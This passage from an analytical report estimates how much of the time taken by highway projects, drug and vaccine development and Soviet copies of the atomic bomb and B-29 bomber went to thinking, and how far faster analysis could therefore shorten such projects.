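|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives analysis | 16 months | 131 months | 56% |
| Preliminary engineering | 12 months | 53 months | 27% |
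| Final design | 6 months | 41 months | 17% |

The nine projects took an average of eight and a half years from the start of the alternatives analysis to the funding agreement. Final design, the phase most like pure drafting, took about a sixth of that time, while choosing what to build took more than half. Analysts can compare two rail routes in months, so the 131-month alternatives analysis in Portland, Oregon, probably included long periods when local governments were arguing, looking for money or attending to something else.

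These records still do not show what people were doing between the gates. A second study, by the consultants Deloitte, found that three projects that did not seek this federal money generally took less time than six that did. The approval process may have added months, but three projects are too few to establish that, and cities may have chosen not to seek federal money for their simplest lines.

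### What holds projects up before construction

The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2011 that environmental review, which politicians often blame for the delays, is "typically not the greatest source of delay" in surface transport projects. It found that agreeing on what to build, finding the money and dealing with residents, utilities and railways also take up much of the time. It called the evidence scant and anecdotal, since most of it came from officials' memories. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, has reached the same conclusion about reviews in general, partly by citing the 2011 finding.

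Some of that evidence comes from a survey in 2002 and 2003 in which FHWA asked its field staff for the main reason environmental impact statements had fallen behind.

| Main reason for delay | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 18% |
| Local controversy | 16% |
| Low priority for the state or locality | 15% |
| Complexity of the project | 13% |
| Review by environmental agencies | 8% |
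| Fish, wildlife and endangered species | 7% |
| Historic preservation | 6% |
| Wetlands | 4% |

Funding, controversy and low priority account for 49% of the answers, and all three are forms of institutional waiting. Complexity is the closest match to thinking time, although some of the complex projects may also have had environmental problems. The survey counted answers rather than months of delay, so a reason that was rarely given could still have caused long delays. It also covered only delays, so it left out the analysis that a review needs even when it runs on time.

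Officials can also name the wrong cause. In an example from FHWA, a local government might ask for a change to a road. The design office then has to redraw it, the land office has to buy different plots, and the environmental staff have to repeat their studies. The delay appears in the records of whichever office is redoing its work. FHWA added that nobody could tell whether a delay made a project late without working out the critical path.

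The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of the Environmental Review Process in Federally Funded Highway Projects* (2012) says that a review may stop and restart for reasons unrelated to the environment, such as a change in a state's budget, which is another reason to treat the length of a review with caution. Agencies also use the NEPA review to organize their compliance with other laws, including those on endangered species, clean water and historic sites, and those laws would still apply if NEPA were abolished.

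More recent explanations come from agencies that missed the one-year deadline for an environmental assessment, a shorter study than an impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality has published their reasons case by case. Most of the cases are small permits for docks, dredging or housing, but they show how many kinds of waiting can occur within one review:

- At Fort Meade in Maryland, three organizations had signed the finding for a military cyber facility by December 2024. The document then sat in the base's legal office from January, and the review ended only in late May.
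- At Beale Air Force Base in California, staff found unmapped wetlands on the site of two new entrance gates. The base had also lost half its natural resources staff, and another assessment took precedence. The Air Force said the delay would have no effect on its mission because it had not yet funded the gates.
- In Maryland, a nearly complete assessment for new highway lanes was on hold until a court case ended.
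- In South Carolina, the Army Corps of Engineers was still compiling more than 3,000 public comments on a road scheme and deciding whether it needed a full impact statement.

Faster analysis would have helped most in South Carolina. It might also have helped with the many permit delays that the Corps said might have been caused by a large workload, because overworked reviewers could have reached waiting files sooner. Even instant analysis would not have helped with the document at Fort Meade. At Beale, it could have shortened the assessment, but the gates would not have been built any sooner because they had no budget.

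### U.S. Highway 290

These causes combined in the largest of the GAO's six roads, 15 miles of six-lane divided highway in Texas, which took 15 years and 3 months, not counting the planning phase. Preliminary design and environmental review took 9 years and 8 months, final design and land acquisition took 10 years, and construction took 3 years and 1 month. Those phases add up to almost 23 years, so they must have overlapped a great deal.

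The state had expected to finish preliminary design and environmental review in about three years. It took six years and seven months longer. Officials told the GAO this was because designers had to change the access to the road several times to accommodate a historic property, and because the state had to deal with previously unknown wetlands. Finding the wetlands was physical learning. Redrawing the access was thinking time, although the designers may also have had to wait for approval of each version.

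Land acquisition overran by four years and seven months. Owners refused the state's offers, so the state had to take their property through condemnation, the legal process for compulsory purchase. Utility companies also had to adjust their lines. After construction began, slopes on the site proved unstable, and engineers had to redesign part of the work.

Nobody recorded how long the whole project was stopped waiting for a drawing or a calculation. Each year of such delay would add 6.6 percentage points to the narrow share. Three years in total would bring the narrow share to 20%, and faster thinking could then speed up the project by a factor of at most 1.24, even though the broad share was 80%.

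### A rough division of the years before construction

At the midpoints of FHWA's ranges, a highway takes 14 years, ten of them before construction, so its broad share is 71%. The division below is a rough judgement based on what happens in each phase, because nobody has measured it.

| Phase | Length | Thinking | Physical learning | Institutional waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.5 years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
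| Preliminary design and environmental review | 3 years | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Final design and land acquisition | 2.5 years | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Total before construction | 10 years | 2 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

Most of the planning phase counts as waiting because a state has to fit the road into its long-range and short-range transport plans, consult the public and show that it will have the money. In preliminary design, engineers calculate and draw, but crews also have to survey the land, test the soil and count traffic, and outside agencies have to respond. Up to 60 federal laws can apply. In the next phase, engineers draw up detailed plans while officials find out who owns each plot, negotiate a price and sometimes go to court.

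On these figures, the narrow share is two years out of 14, or 14%, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 1.17. If thinking took four of the 14 years and waiting took two fewer, the limit would be 1.4. If all ten years before construction were thinking that held up everything else, it would be 3.5.

The broad share can be much larger than the narrow share because a road project may go for months without anybody working on it. The engineers and reviewers have other projects, and a decision that takes an afternoon may have to wait for the next budget or the next public meeting. Some of their work can also run late without delaying the project, such as drawing up plans while the state is still negotiating for land.

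Experience with emergencies supports the same conclusion. FHWA concluded that the usual causes of delay, such as lack of funding, low priority and local controversy, may diminish after a bridge collapse. Rebuilding a bridge on the same site also requires less design, so such cases do not isolate the effect of institutional waiting.

### Whether better analysis would reduce the waiting

The division above counts waiting as time that thinking cannot shorten. One objection is that projects often wait because the first analysis was poor. If a road's first design avoided the historic building, dealt with the neighbours' likely complaints and survived legal challenges, the state would spend less time on redesign, objections and lawsuits.

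If instant, better analysis also removed a quarter of the 6.5 years of institutional waiting, the 14-year highway would take 10.4 years, a speed-up of 1.35. If it removed half, the highway would take 8.75 years, a speed-up of 1.6. On Highway 290, removing the whole overrun in preliminary design would have cut at most 79 of the 183 months, a speed-up of 1.76. The actual reduction would probably have been smaller, because court cases against owners who refused to sell would still have been necessary.

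Redesign is common. A study of highway reviews in Oregon in the 1990s found that design changes caused delays in 83% of projects, and that the concerns of citizens or property owners did so in 75%. BCG thinks British projects are slow to reach construction partly because designers regularly have to repeat the design phase. But many of the Oregon changes were made because residents asked for things such as new traffic lights. Designers with better tools might have predicted some of those requests, and would have had to learn about the others by showing people a plan and waiting for a response.

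The Army Corps of Engineers told the GAO that some permit applications in Texas arrived incomplete or inaccurate, which lengthened its reviews. Better preparation could prevent this at little expense, and it is one of the tasks that developers of AI permitting tools are targeting. BCG gives an example of duplicated analysis from Britain, where the developers of five offshore wind farms were each working out how to limit similar environmental effects between 2018 and 2021. The projects' delays totaled two and a half years. BCG recommends that developers share data and reuse solutions that regulators have already accepted.

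American agencies can already reuse analysis through tiering, in which an agency first studies a whole programme or region and later reviews of individual projects build on that study. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) found that tiered impact statements for low-carbon energy and related projects took less time than standard ones. A tiered environmental assessment, which can sometimes replace a full impact statement, was also typically faster than one. This is some of the best evidence that analysis done in advance can shorten a later review. But they did not count the time spent on the original study, and only about 12% of the assessments and statements were programme-wide or tiered. Agencies may also have picked easier projects for tiering.

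Early consultation seems to help too. In 1997 North Carolina began to involve the interested agencies at the start of a highway project, which cut permit processing from years to months, according to the GAO. FHWA also looked at seven highway impact statements that took less than three years, and its staff attributed the speed to early coordination between agencies. In six of the seven cases, however, the state had made the road a priority, so coordination may not be the only reason they were fast. Coordination also depends on officials being available at the right time, which faster analysis does not guarantee.

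The evidence on litigation is harder to interpret. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank in Washington, found that agencies that spent longer preparing their environmental documents were more likely to win in court. The US Forest Service, which prepares its documents quickly, was 1.4 times as likely to face a lawsuit as other agencies. If courts reward thorough analysis, a faster analyst could produce equally thorough documents in less time and avoid some lawsuits. But if the extra months went on meetings that won over potential opponents, faster analysis would eliminate few of those months. The Forest Service manages land that people often fight over, so it might face more lawsuits however long it spent on its documents. Opponents could also use faster analysis to find faults in agencies' documents.

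## Drug and vaccine development: time spent on design, laboratory work and human trials

Most of the years spent developing a new medicine go to making and testing compounds, because nobody can calculate in advance how a compound will behave in a human body. A company has to test it in cells and animals, and then give it to people. Highway projects differ in that most of the time before construction is spent waiting for institutions.

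### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, often a protein involved in a disease. Researchers screen large collections of compounds for "hits", which have some effect on the target, and chemists develop the best hits into "leads". In lead optimization, chemists keep altering a lead until it is potent enough, lasts long enough in the body and does no obvious harm. In preclinical work, researchers then test the chosen compound in animals, partly to find a safe first dose for people.

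Human trials normally come in three phases. Phase I tests safety and dosage in a small group, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. The company then applies to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Two older studies give lengths for these stages. Paul, Mytelka and Dunwiddie (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, modelled a typical project using industry benchmarks and data from the drug company Eli Lilly, their employer. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, surveyed ten companies about 106 randomly selected drugs that the companies had originated themselves and that were first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. They oversampled drugs that had stayed in development longer and weighted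 the results to correct for this.

| Stage | Paul and colleagues (years) | DiMasi and colleagues (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hits | 1.0 | Not counted |
| Turning hits into leads | 1.5 | Not counted |
| Lead optimization | 2.0 | 2.6, including preclinical work |
| Preclinical work | 1.0 | Included above |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 1.3 |
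| Total | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Share before human trials | 41% | 24% |

The shares differ mainly because they are measured from different starting points. DiMasi and colleagues start when a chemist first makes or isolates the compound, since they found that earlier discovery work had "no clear starting point". A third possible start is the day a company first raises money. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers nine companies and gives median times from first financing of 5.1 years to phase I and 13.5 years to approval, so about 38% of the time came before human trials.

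The DiMasi column shows the time from the start of each phase to the start of the next step. The phases overlapped, so their full durations were longer, averaging 33 months for Phase I, 38 for Phase II and 45 for Phase III. Phase III typically continued for 14 months after the company applied for approval.

If everything before human trials were thinking that the rest of the work had to wait for, faster thinking would speed up development by a factor of at most 1.69 with the first set of figures and 1.32 with the second.

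### Newer figures for human trials

More recent studies measure the time from the start of human testing. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) and *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) cover drugs the FDA approved over several years, excluding those without a usable starting date. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* (Demirci, Knicley and Fiorentino, 2024) covers only drugs for rare diseases. *Accelerating Drug Development* (Smith, Hart and colleagues), written for IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, uses a commercial database.

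| Study | Sample | Interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 405 of the 440 new drugs the FDA approved in 2010–2020 | First human study to approval | 8.3 years |
| Wong and colleagues | 340 of the 367 drugs the FDA approved in 2015–2022 | Application to begin human testing to approval | 7.0 years with an expedited programme, 8.3 without |
| Demirci and colleagues | 72 rare-disease drugs the FDA approved from June 2020 to May 2023 | First trial to application for approval | 7.2 years |
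| Smith and colleagues | Drugs first approved anywhere in 2020–2024, except for COVID-19 | Start of phase I to approval | About 8 years |

These medians are close to the 8.1 years in the DiMasi study, so the share of development time spent before human trials has probably changed little. Adding 2.6 years of laboratory work to a median of 8.3 years puts that share at 24%, and adding 5.5 years puts it at 40%.

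IQVIA also publishes a yearly figure for how long whole programmes take, from phase I to approval. It fell to 8.9 years in 2024 and rose to 10 in 2025, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) had put the 2024 figure at 9.3 years, so a change of a few months from one year to the next may not mean much.

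All these samples contain only drugs that succeeded. DiMasi and colleagues estimated that regulators eventually approve about 12% of the drugs that enter human trials. At that rate, a company must test an average of eight to nine candidates for each approval. If better analysis doubled the success rate, it would need to test about four. Patients with an untreated disease might then get a drug years sooner, even if every trial took as long as before. But companies often test several candidates at once, which would reduce the time saved.

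### Thinking in the laboratory stages

Researchers spend most of the discovery stage making and testing candidates. In lead optimization, a chemist proposes a change to a molecule, a laboratory makes the new version, and colleagues test it in cells and sometimes in animals. The chemist uses the results to choose the next change. If the chemist needs one week of a six-week cycle to decide what to make, thinking takes 17% of the time, and instant thinking would shorten the cycle to five weeks.

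Suppose thinking takes a fifth of the 4.5 years that Paul and colleagues allow before preclinical work, and none of the preclinical year, when researchers mostly dose animals and watch them. Thinking then takes 0.9 of the 13.5 years, or 7%, so even instant thinking would speed up development by a factor of only 1.07. The one-fifth share is a guess, because published studies of drug development times rarely separate designing a compound from making it.

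Better predictions could save more time than this by reducing the number of cycles. If chemists needed half as many cycles to get from a hit to a finished compound, they would save 1.75 years, a speed-up of 1.15. This is one aim of companies that design drugs with AI.

Animal studies are harder to shorten by prediction, because researchers have to wait for the animals to fall ill, recover or show side effects. *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?* found a median of four years between a multiple sclerosis drug's first animal study and its first trial in patients. Developers probably spent some of that time raising money or making enough of the drug.

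The laboratory stages have shortened considerably in the past. DiMasi and colleagues found that the average time from synthesis to first human test fell from 52.0 months in their previous study to 31.2 months, a drop of 40%. Over the same period, the time from first human test to the application for approval grew by 8.7 months, which offset about two fifths of the time saved.

### What fills the years of human trials

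IQVIA's figures allow a rough division of a ten-year programme. Recruiting patients took an average of 16.3 months per trial in 2025. The gaps between trials added up to 17 months per programme in 2024, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports an increase of three months. The medians in the Wong study suggest that review takes about a year. If the programme consists of three trials in sequence, recruitment takes about 49 months, which leaves roughly 40 months for everything else.

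| Part of the programme | Months | Is there a biological minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment for three trials | 49 | No, but it depends on how many suitable patients exist |
| Gaps between trials | 20 | No |
| Dosing, follow-up, preparation and data analysis | 39 | Yes, for dosing and follow-up |
| Regulatory review | 12 | No |
| Total | 120 | |

The table probably overstates recruitment time, because doctors start treating the first patients while others are still joining, and small phase I trials can fill quickly. Even so, recruitment probably takes at least a year or two of the total. Doctors have to find patients who meet the criteria and agree to take part, and a company can only speed this up by opening more sites or relaxing the criteria. Demirci and colleagues say that recruiting for rare diseases is harder still because the patients are geographically dispersed.

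Thinking is most likely to cause delay in the gaps between trials, when a company has to interpret the last trial, decide whether to go on, and plan the next one. It may also have to raise money, consult regulators and manufacture more of the drug. An IQVIA executive blames late decisions and badly coordinated resources for much of the delay, and he expects AI to shorten it. His company sells services for this purpose, but the gaps have varied a lot, from 32 months in 2022, during the pandemic, to 17 months in 2024.

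A generous estimate counts half of the gaps, half of the review and three months of data analysis per trial as thinking, for a total of 25 of the 120 months, or 21%. Adding the 5.5 laboratory years from the model by Paul and colleagues, of which 0.9 are thinking, gives a narrow share of 19% for the whole project and a speed-up limit of 1.24.

Dosing and follow-up have a minimum duration because the body needs time to respond. A trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks has to run long enough for heart attacks to occur. Smith and colleagues suggest that trials in chronic autoimmune diseases may take longer for a similar reason. Of the fields they compared, immunology had the longest median, at 9.2 years, and infectious diseases had the shortest, at 7.6 years.

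When a trial counts events such as infections or deaths, its length also depends on how common they are. If N people receive the placebo and a fraction r of them fall ill each month, the trial collects about N × r cases a month. To reach E cases it needs roughly

E / (N × r) months.

If 15,000 people receive a placebo and 0.5% of them fall ill each month, 150 cases accumulate in two months. At 0.05% a month, that takes 20 months. The company could recruit ten times as many people rather than wait, but recruiting them also takes time.

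A trial can avoid some of this wait by measuring a surrogate, an early sign that predicts the outcome patients care about. In cancer, doctors can often see a tumour shrink long before they can tell whether patients live longer. Under the FDA's accelerated approval programme, a company can sell a drug based on such evidence while it completes further trials. Brown and colleagues found that accelerated approval was associated with three fewer years of clinical development, after adjusting for other factors. The lung cancer drug sotorasib went from phase I to approval in about 2.8 years, based on tumour responses. Sotorasib was exceptional, though, and drugs that shrink tumours strikingly may be most likely to qualify for accelerated approval.

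Faster thinking could therefore help if it led researchers to better surrogates. They would still need data from completed trials to show that a surrogate predicts the outcome, and for a new kind of disease or drug those data may not exist.

Experience can also shorten trials. Elexacaftor, for the lung disease cystic fibrosis, went from human testing to approval in 1,043 days without accelerated approval. The same company's earlier cystic fibrosis drugs each took more than 2,000 days. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to experience and greater certainty about what regulators wanted.

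Biology sets no minimum time for regulatory review, and the length varies with priority. Demirci and colleagues found that the median FDA review for rare-disease drugs took 244 days overall, but 455 days for the seven drugs outside any expedited programme. Reviewers do a good deal of thinking in that time, but applications also wait in queues. Faster preparation might help most by getting applications right the first time. In the Brown study, failing to win first-round approval lengthened the review by 829 days.

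### Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine

The clearest measurement of design time comes from the COVID-19 vaccine made by the American company Moderna with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells follow those instructions to make the spike protein found on the virus's surface, which the immune system learns to recognize. Designing the vaccine therefore meant choosing a genetic sequence, which researchers could do on a computer without a sample of the virus.

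Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. According to a Moderna press release, the company and the NIH settled the vaccine's sequence on 13 January, completed the first batch on 7 February and shipped it on 24 February. Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020) dates the first injection to 16 March, 63 days after the design. NIAID's *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020), from the NIH institute that helped develop the vaccine, announced the start of phase III on 27 July. Moderna requested emergency authorization on 30 November, and the FDA granted it on 18 December.

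| Dates in 2020 | Main activity | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 January | Designing the vaccine | 2 | 0.6% |
| 13 January–7 February | Making the first batch | 25 | 7% |
| 7–24 February | Testing the batch | 17 | 5% |
| 24 February–16 March | Delivery and final preparations for phase I | 21 | 6% |
| 16 March–27 July | Phase I, phase II and animal studies | 133 | 39% |
| 27 July–30 November | Phase III, up to the request for authorization | 126 | 37% |
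| 30 November–18 December | FDA review | 18 | 5% |
| Total | | 342 | |

Everything before the first injection took 65 of the 342 days, or 19%. Design took two days, and if it had been instantaneous, the FDA could have authorized the vaccine on 16 December instead of 18 December.

Scientists also had to think after 13 January, to plan trials, choose a dose, interpret results and review the application. A generous estimate would count all of the FDA's 18-day review and the 21 days before the first injection as thinking that delayed everything else. Adding the two days of design gives 41 days, or 12% of the total, which would limit the speed-up from faster thinking to a factor of 1.14.

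Most of the 133 days between the first injection and phase III were spent learning from physical tests. In slides for the US government's vaccine advisers, Moderna (2020) said that before starting phase III it needed safety and immune-response data collected after the second dose in phase I, a safety report from phase II, and animal studies showing that the vaccine protected against infection and did not make the disease worse. Phase I volunteers received their doses 28 days apart, as *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* describes, and an immune response takes further days to develop.

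Phase III again spaced the two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only infections that began at least 14 days after the second, so no participant could contribute to that result until 42 days after their first injection. The FDA also wanted half the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after the second dose, so that side effects had time to appear. With the 28 days between doses, that meant a minimum of about 89 days for a typical participant. Phase III took 126 days up to the request for authorization, including the time Moderna needed to recruit about 30,000 people.

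Regulators chose the two months of follow-up partly by judging how much risk to accept, and they could have asked for less. The 42 days depended on the dosing schedule and on how quickly people develop immunity. A different vaccine might work with one dose, but researchers would still have to test it to find out.

### The research behind the two days

Moderna designed the vaccine in two days, but scientists had already spent years solving the difficult problems. The spike protein changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and antibodies work best if the immune system has seen the original shape. Before 2020, researchers had found mutations that hold the spikes of related coronaviruses in that shape. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Development Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* describes how the vaccine's developers applied this design to the new virus, so that manufacturing could begin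 as soon as the sequence was public.

The objection is right about the starting date. Counted from 2013, when scientists at the NIH and elsewhere published the structure of a similar protein from another respiratory virus and used it to design a better vaccine, the project took almost eight years instead of eleven months. The two days of design work are then a poor measure of how much thinking the vaccine needed.

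But much of the earlier research was also laboratory work. Scientists needed detailed images of real proteins to see which parts moved. They then had to make mutated versions, check whether cells could produce them in quantity and measure animals' antibody responses to them. Other groups spent years finding fatty particles that could carry mRNA into cells safely. Moderna had tested other mRNA vaccines in people before the pandemic.

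Nobody has recorded how the seven years from 2013 to the start of 2020 were divided between thinking and other activities. If a quarter of them went to thinking that held up everything else, the narrow share from 2013 to authorization would be 22%, with a speed-up limit of 1.28. If half did, the share would be 44% and the limit 1.79. The higher share seems unlikely, because the work was not a continuous effort to make this vaccine. Interest in coronavirus vaccines had faded after the SARS outbreak of 2002–2004, and some of the delay came from a lack of demand and money.

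Computers that could predict a protein's shape and the effect of each mutation would have replaced some of the laboratory work. They might have allowed researchers to design the stabilized spike years earlier. An earlier design would not have brought the vaccine forward, because the virus appeared only in 2019 and the design was ready when it was needed. Such predictions would matter much more in an outbreak of a virus from a family nobody had studied in this way.

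HIV shows how large the design problem can be. Researchers identified the virus in 1983, and four decades later no regulator had licensed a vaccine against it. Better theory might help, but it took large human trials to show that several promising candidates didn't work.

Some of the preparation was organizational. Before the sequence was public, Moderna and the NIH agreed on a trial run to learn how fast they could respond to a new virus, according to *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*, from Boston Magazine. Moderna's record until then was ten months, for a Zika vaccine.

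### How the other months became shorter

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine spent nine months in human trials and review, compared with about eight years for the median drug, but faster analysis explains little of the difference.

Moderna and the government overlapped steps that companies usually take one after another. On 27 April, six weeks after the first phase I injection, Moderna asked the FDA for permission to begin phase II. Phase III began while the company was still following volunteers from the earlier trials. This avoided the long gaps in which a company normally waits for complete results before it pays for the next trial.

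The government also paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. On 16 April a US agency agreed to give Moderna up to $483 million, and on 1 May the company announced a partnership with the manufacturer Lonza that aimed to produce up to a billion doses a year. If the trials had failed, much of this money would have been wasted. Building factories early made doses available when the FDA authorized the vaccine, but it did not shorten the trials.

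High infection rates shortened phase III. Moderna had planned its final analysis for 151 cases of COVID-19. It announced 95 cases on 16 November and 196 two weeks later, 185 of them in the placebo group. With a tenth of the infections, the trial would have had about 20 cases by the end of November and needed many more months. A faster epidemic might not have helped much, because by mid-November the vaccine's effect was already clear and Moderna was still completing the two months of follow-up.

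The review was short because it had priority and because emergency authorization requires less evidence than a full licence. The project took 751 days to reach the full licence, which the FDA granted in January 2022, and the two days of design were 0.3% of that time.

Some COVID-19 treatments took longer. *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19* found that treatments became available between 92 and 1,154 days after the World Health Organization declared an emergency. For many of them, clinical studies took up most of that time, even though regulators and companies were treating them as urgent. Some of the fastest were drugs that companies had already developed for other diseases.

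### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for emergency authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. Its main advocate is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund that also paid for Moderna's first batch. CEPI compares the target with the 326 days taken for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first COVID-19 vaccine that a Western regulator authorized.

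Moderna's dates show how difficult this would be. Day 100 was 20 April 2020, when phase I had been running for five weeks. The first volunteer was due a second dose on day 93 and would have been two weeks past it on day 107. The same dosing schedule and two-week wait would take 42 days, leaving at most 58 of the 100 days for design, manufacturing, approval of the trial, data analysis and the final review, even if the regulator accepted results from the first few volunteers.

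The plan therefore depends on doing most of the work before an outbreak. Researchers would develop prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic and take some of them through early human trials. When a new virus appeared, they would change the vaccine's genetic sequence and keep the rest, much as manufacturers update seasonal influenza vaccines each year. Regulators could rely on what they already knew about the prototype's safety and dose.

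CEPI also wants trial sites and paperwork ready in advance, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. The largest time saving would come from phase III. A regulator could authorize the vaccine for people at high risk based on the immune response in a smaller trial, then measure protection as people used it, instead of waiting for enough people to catch the disease. That would remove most of the 126 days that Moderna needed, but people would be given a vaccine whose effectiveness was still uncertain.

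Design accounts for little of these savings because it already took only two days. Faster thinking could contribute more to the research done beforehand, since about 25 virus families are known to infect people and each needs its own research. It could also help identify which immune responses predict protection. For COVID-19, however, scientists needed the large phase III trials to establish that link, because they did so by comparing antibody levels in vaccinated people who caught the disease with levels in those who did not.

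## Copied designs and record-speed construction

Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because the hard part of the design already existed. Other projects have also started from someone else's finished work, and the time they still took gives a rough estimate of how long a project would take if thinking were instant. Projects built at record speed show how much people can shorten physical work when they hurry. Neither comparison is controlled, since a copier may be poorer than the original builder and a record-breaker usually has more money or authority than other builders.

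### The Soviet atomic bomb

A copy of Britain's MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, three months after the Americans received theirs. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that the project was still mostly laboratory work in May 1945, when its leaders asked for another 400 people. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the project the country's first priority. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which spies had described in detail.

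| Phase begins | Opening event | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin orders a crash programme | 16 months |
| 25 December 1946 | An experimental reactor in Moscow reaches a chain reaction | 18 months |
| 10 June 1948 | The first production reactor reaches a chain reaction | 10 months |
| 16 April 1949 | Workers separate the first plutonium metal | 4 months |
| 29 August 1949 | First test | |

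The Soviet copy of the American atomic bomb took longer than the original. The Soviets needed 48 months from Stalin's order to their first test, while the Americans needed 42 months from January 1942. From the first chain reaction to the first test, the Americans took 957 days and the Soviets 978.

If design had caused most of the American delay, a country that already had the design should have built a bomb much faster. But the Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, and its industry was in ruins. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin names the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy as the factors that slowed the Soviets most. He also notes that no later country has built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project, though all of them knew it could be done. Most of those countries had less money, and some were in less of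 a hurry.

Uranium was the greatest worry. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get it, and an organization under Groves controlled 97% of the world's known supply. A Soviet search party had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, and about half of them were looking for uranium or mining it. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction. The builders of the first production reactor included prisoners, soldiers and settlers, according to *The construction of the first industrial nuclear reactor for the plutonium production* (2010).

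Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reports that Holloway's book on the Soviet programme says a bomb would have been possible by 1951 or 1952 without them. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates of about two years saved. A bomb in August 1951 or August 1952 would have taken six or seven years from August 1945 instead of four, so the stolen information would have made the programme 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast. Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to do so much work to check and adapt the data. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which summarizes his argument, calls Holloway's figure a subjective guess but finds it believable, since checking a design should be easier than producing one.

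Even if espionage saved two or three years, not all of that was thinking time. The spies also passed on measurements of plutonium, which Soviet physicists could not have made because they had no plutonium. And if Kurchatov was right about the German oxide, that lucky find saved a third to a half as much time as all the espionage.

The copiers still had a lot of thinking to do. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research and let them redo the work. Soviet engineers changed the layout of the production reactor, and leaks and damaged fuel then forced them to take it apart in early 1949. They also had information about the American plants, but produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. American analysts, by contrast, overestimated how long the Soviets would need. In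 October 1946, according to the CIA, they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953.

### The Tu-4 bomber

The Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber in the same years. Several B-29s had made emergency landings in Soviet territory in 1944 after raids on Japanese targets. Andrei Tupolev was already designing a similar bomber, but in June 1945 Stalin ordered him to drop it and copy the B-29 within two years. The project had the highest priority, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

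Soviet engineers dismantled one B-29, kept a second as a reference and kept a third flying. CBS News reports that workers measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and produced 40,000 detailed drawings, and that 900 factories and research institutes took part. The factory in Kazan received its drawings in April 1946, according to Nuclear Companion's *Tupolev Tu-4 production*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) dates the first aircraft's completion to 28 February 1947 and its first flight to 19 May.

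The programme spent about ten months taking the aircraft apart and drawing it, ten months building the first copy and almost three months preparing it to fly. A team with a complete set of American drawings might have skipped most of the first ten months, cutting the total from 23 months to about 13, a speed-up of 1.8. The saving might have been smaller, because the factories also used those months to get ready.

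Much of the work in those ten months was measurement, but some was engineering. Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet to American thicknesses, so engineers had to calculate for each part whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would be strong enough. They kept the aircraft within 1% of its intended weight. Chemists had to identify unfamiliar plastics and lubricants, and the designers fitted Soviet engines and guns. Stalin's order to copy everything exactly probably also saved time, because it ended arguments. When suppliers lobbied for their own products, Tupolev insisted on the Boeing sample.

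Boeing had needed about 25 months from the order for prototypes in August 1940 to the first flight in September 1942, barely longer than the Soviets took. This comparison slightly understates how fast copying was, because the first Soviet aircraft came off a production line and Boeing's was a prototype. The first B-29s for service testing flew in mid-1943, about 34 months after the order. Measured against those aircraft, copying was about 1.5 times as fast, close to the lower estimate for the bomb.

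### The yearly influenza vaccine

Influenza viruses change constantly, so manufacturers make a new version of the vaccine for every season. The World Health Organization recommends which strains to include, at the end of February for the northern hemisphere and the end of September for the southern. The rest of the product stays almost the same, but producing and approving each new version still takes about six to eight months, according to the drug industry's international federation (IFPMA, 2019).

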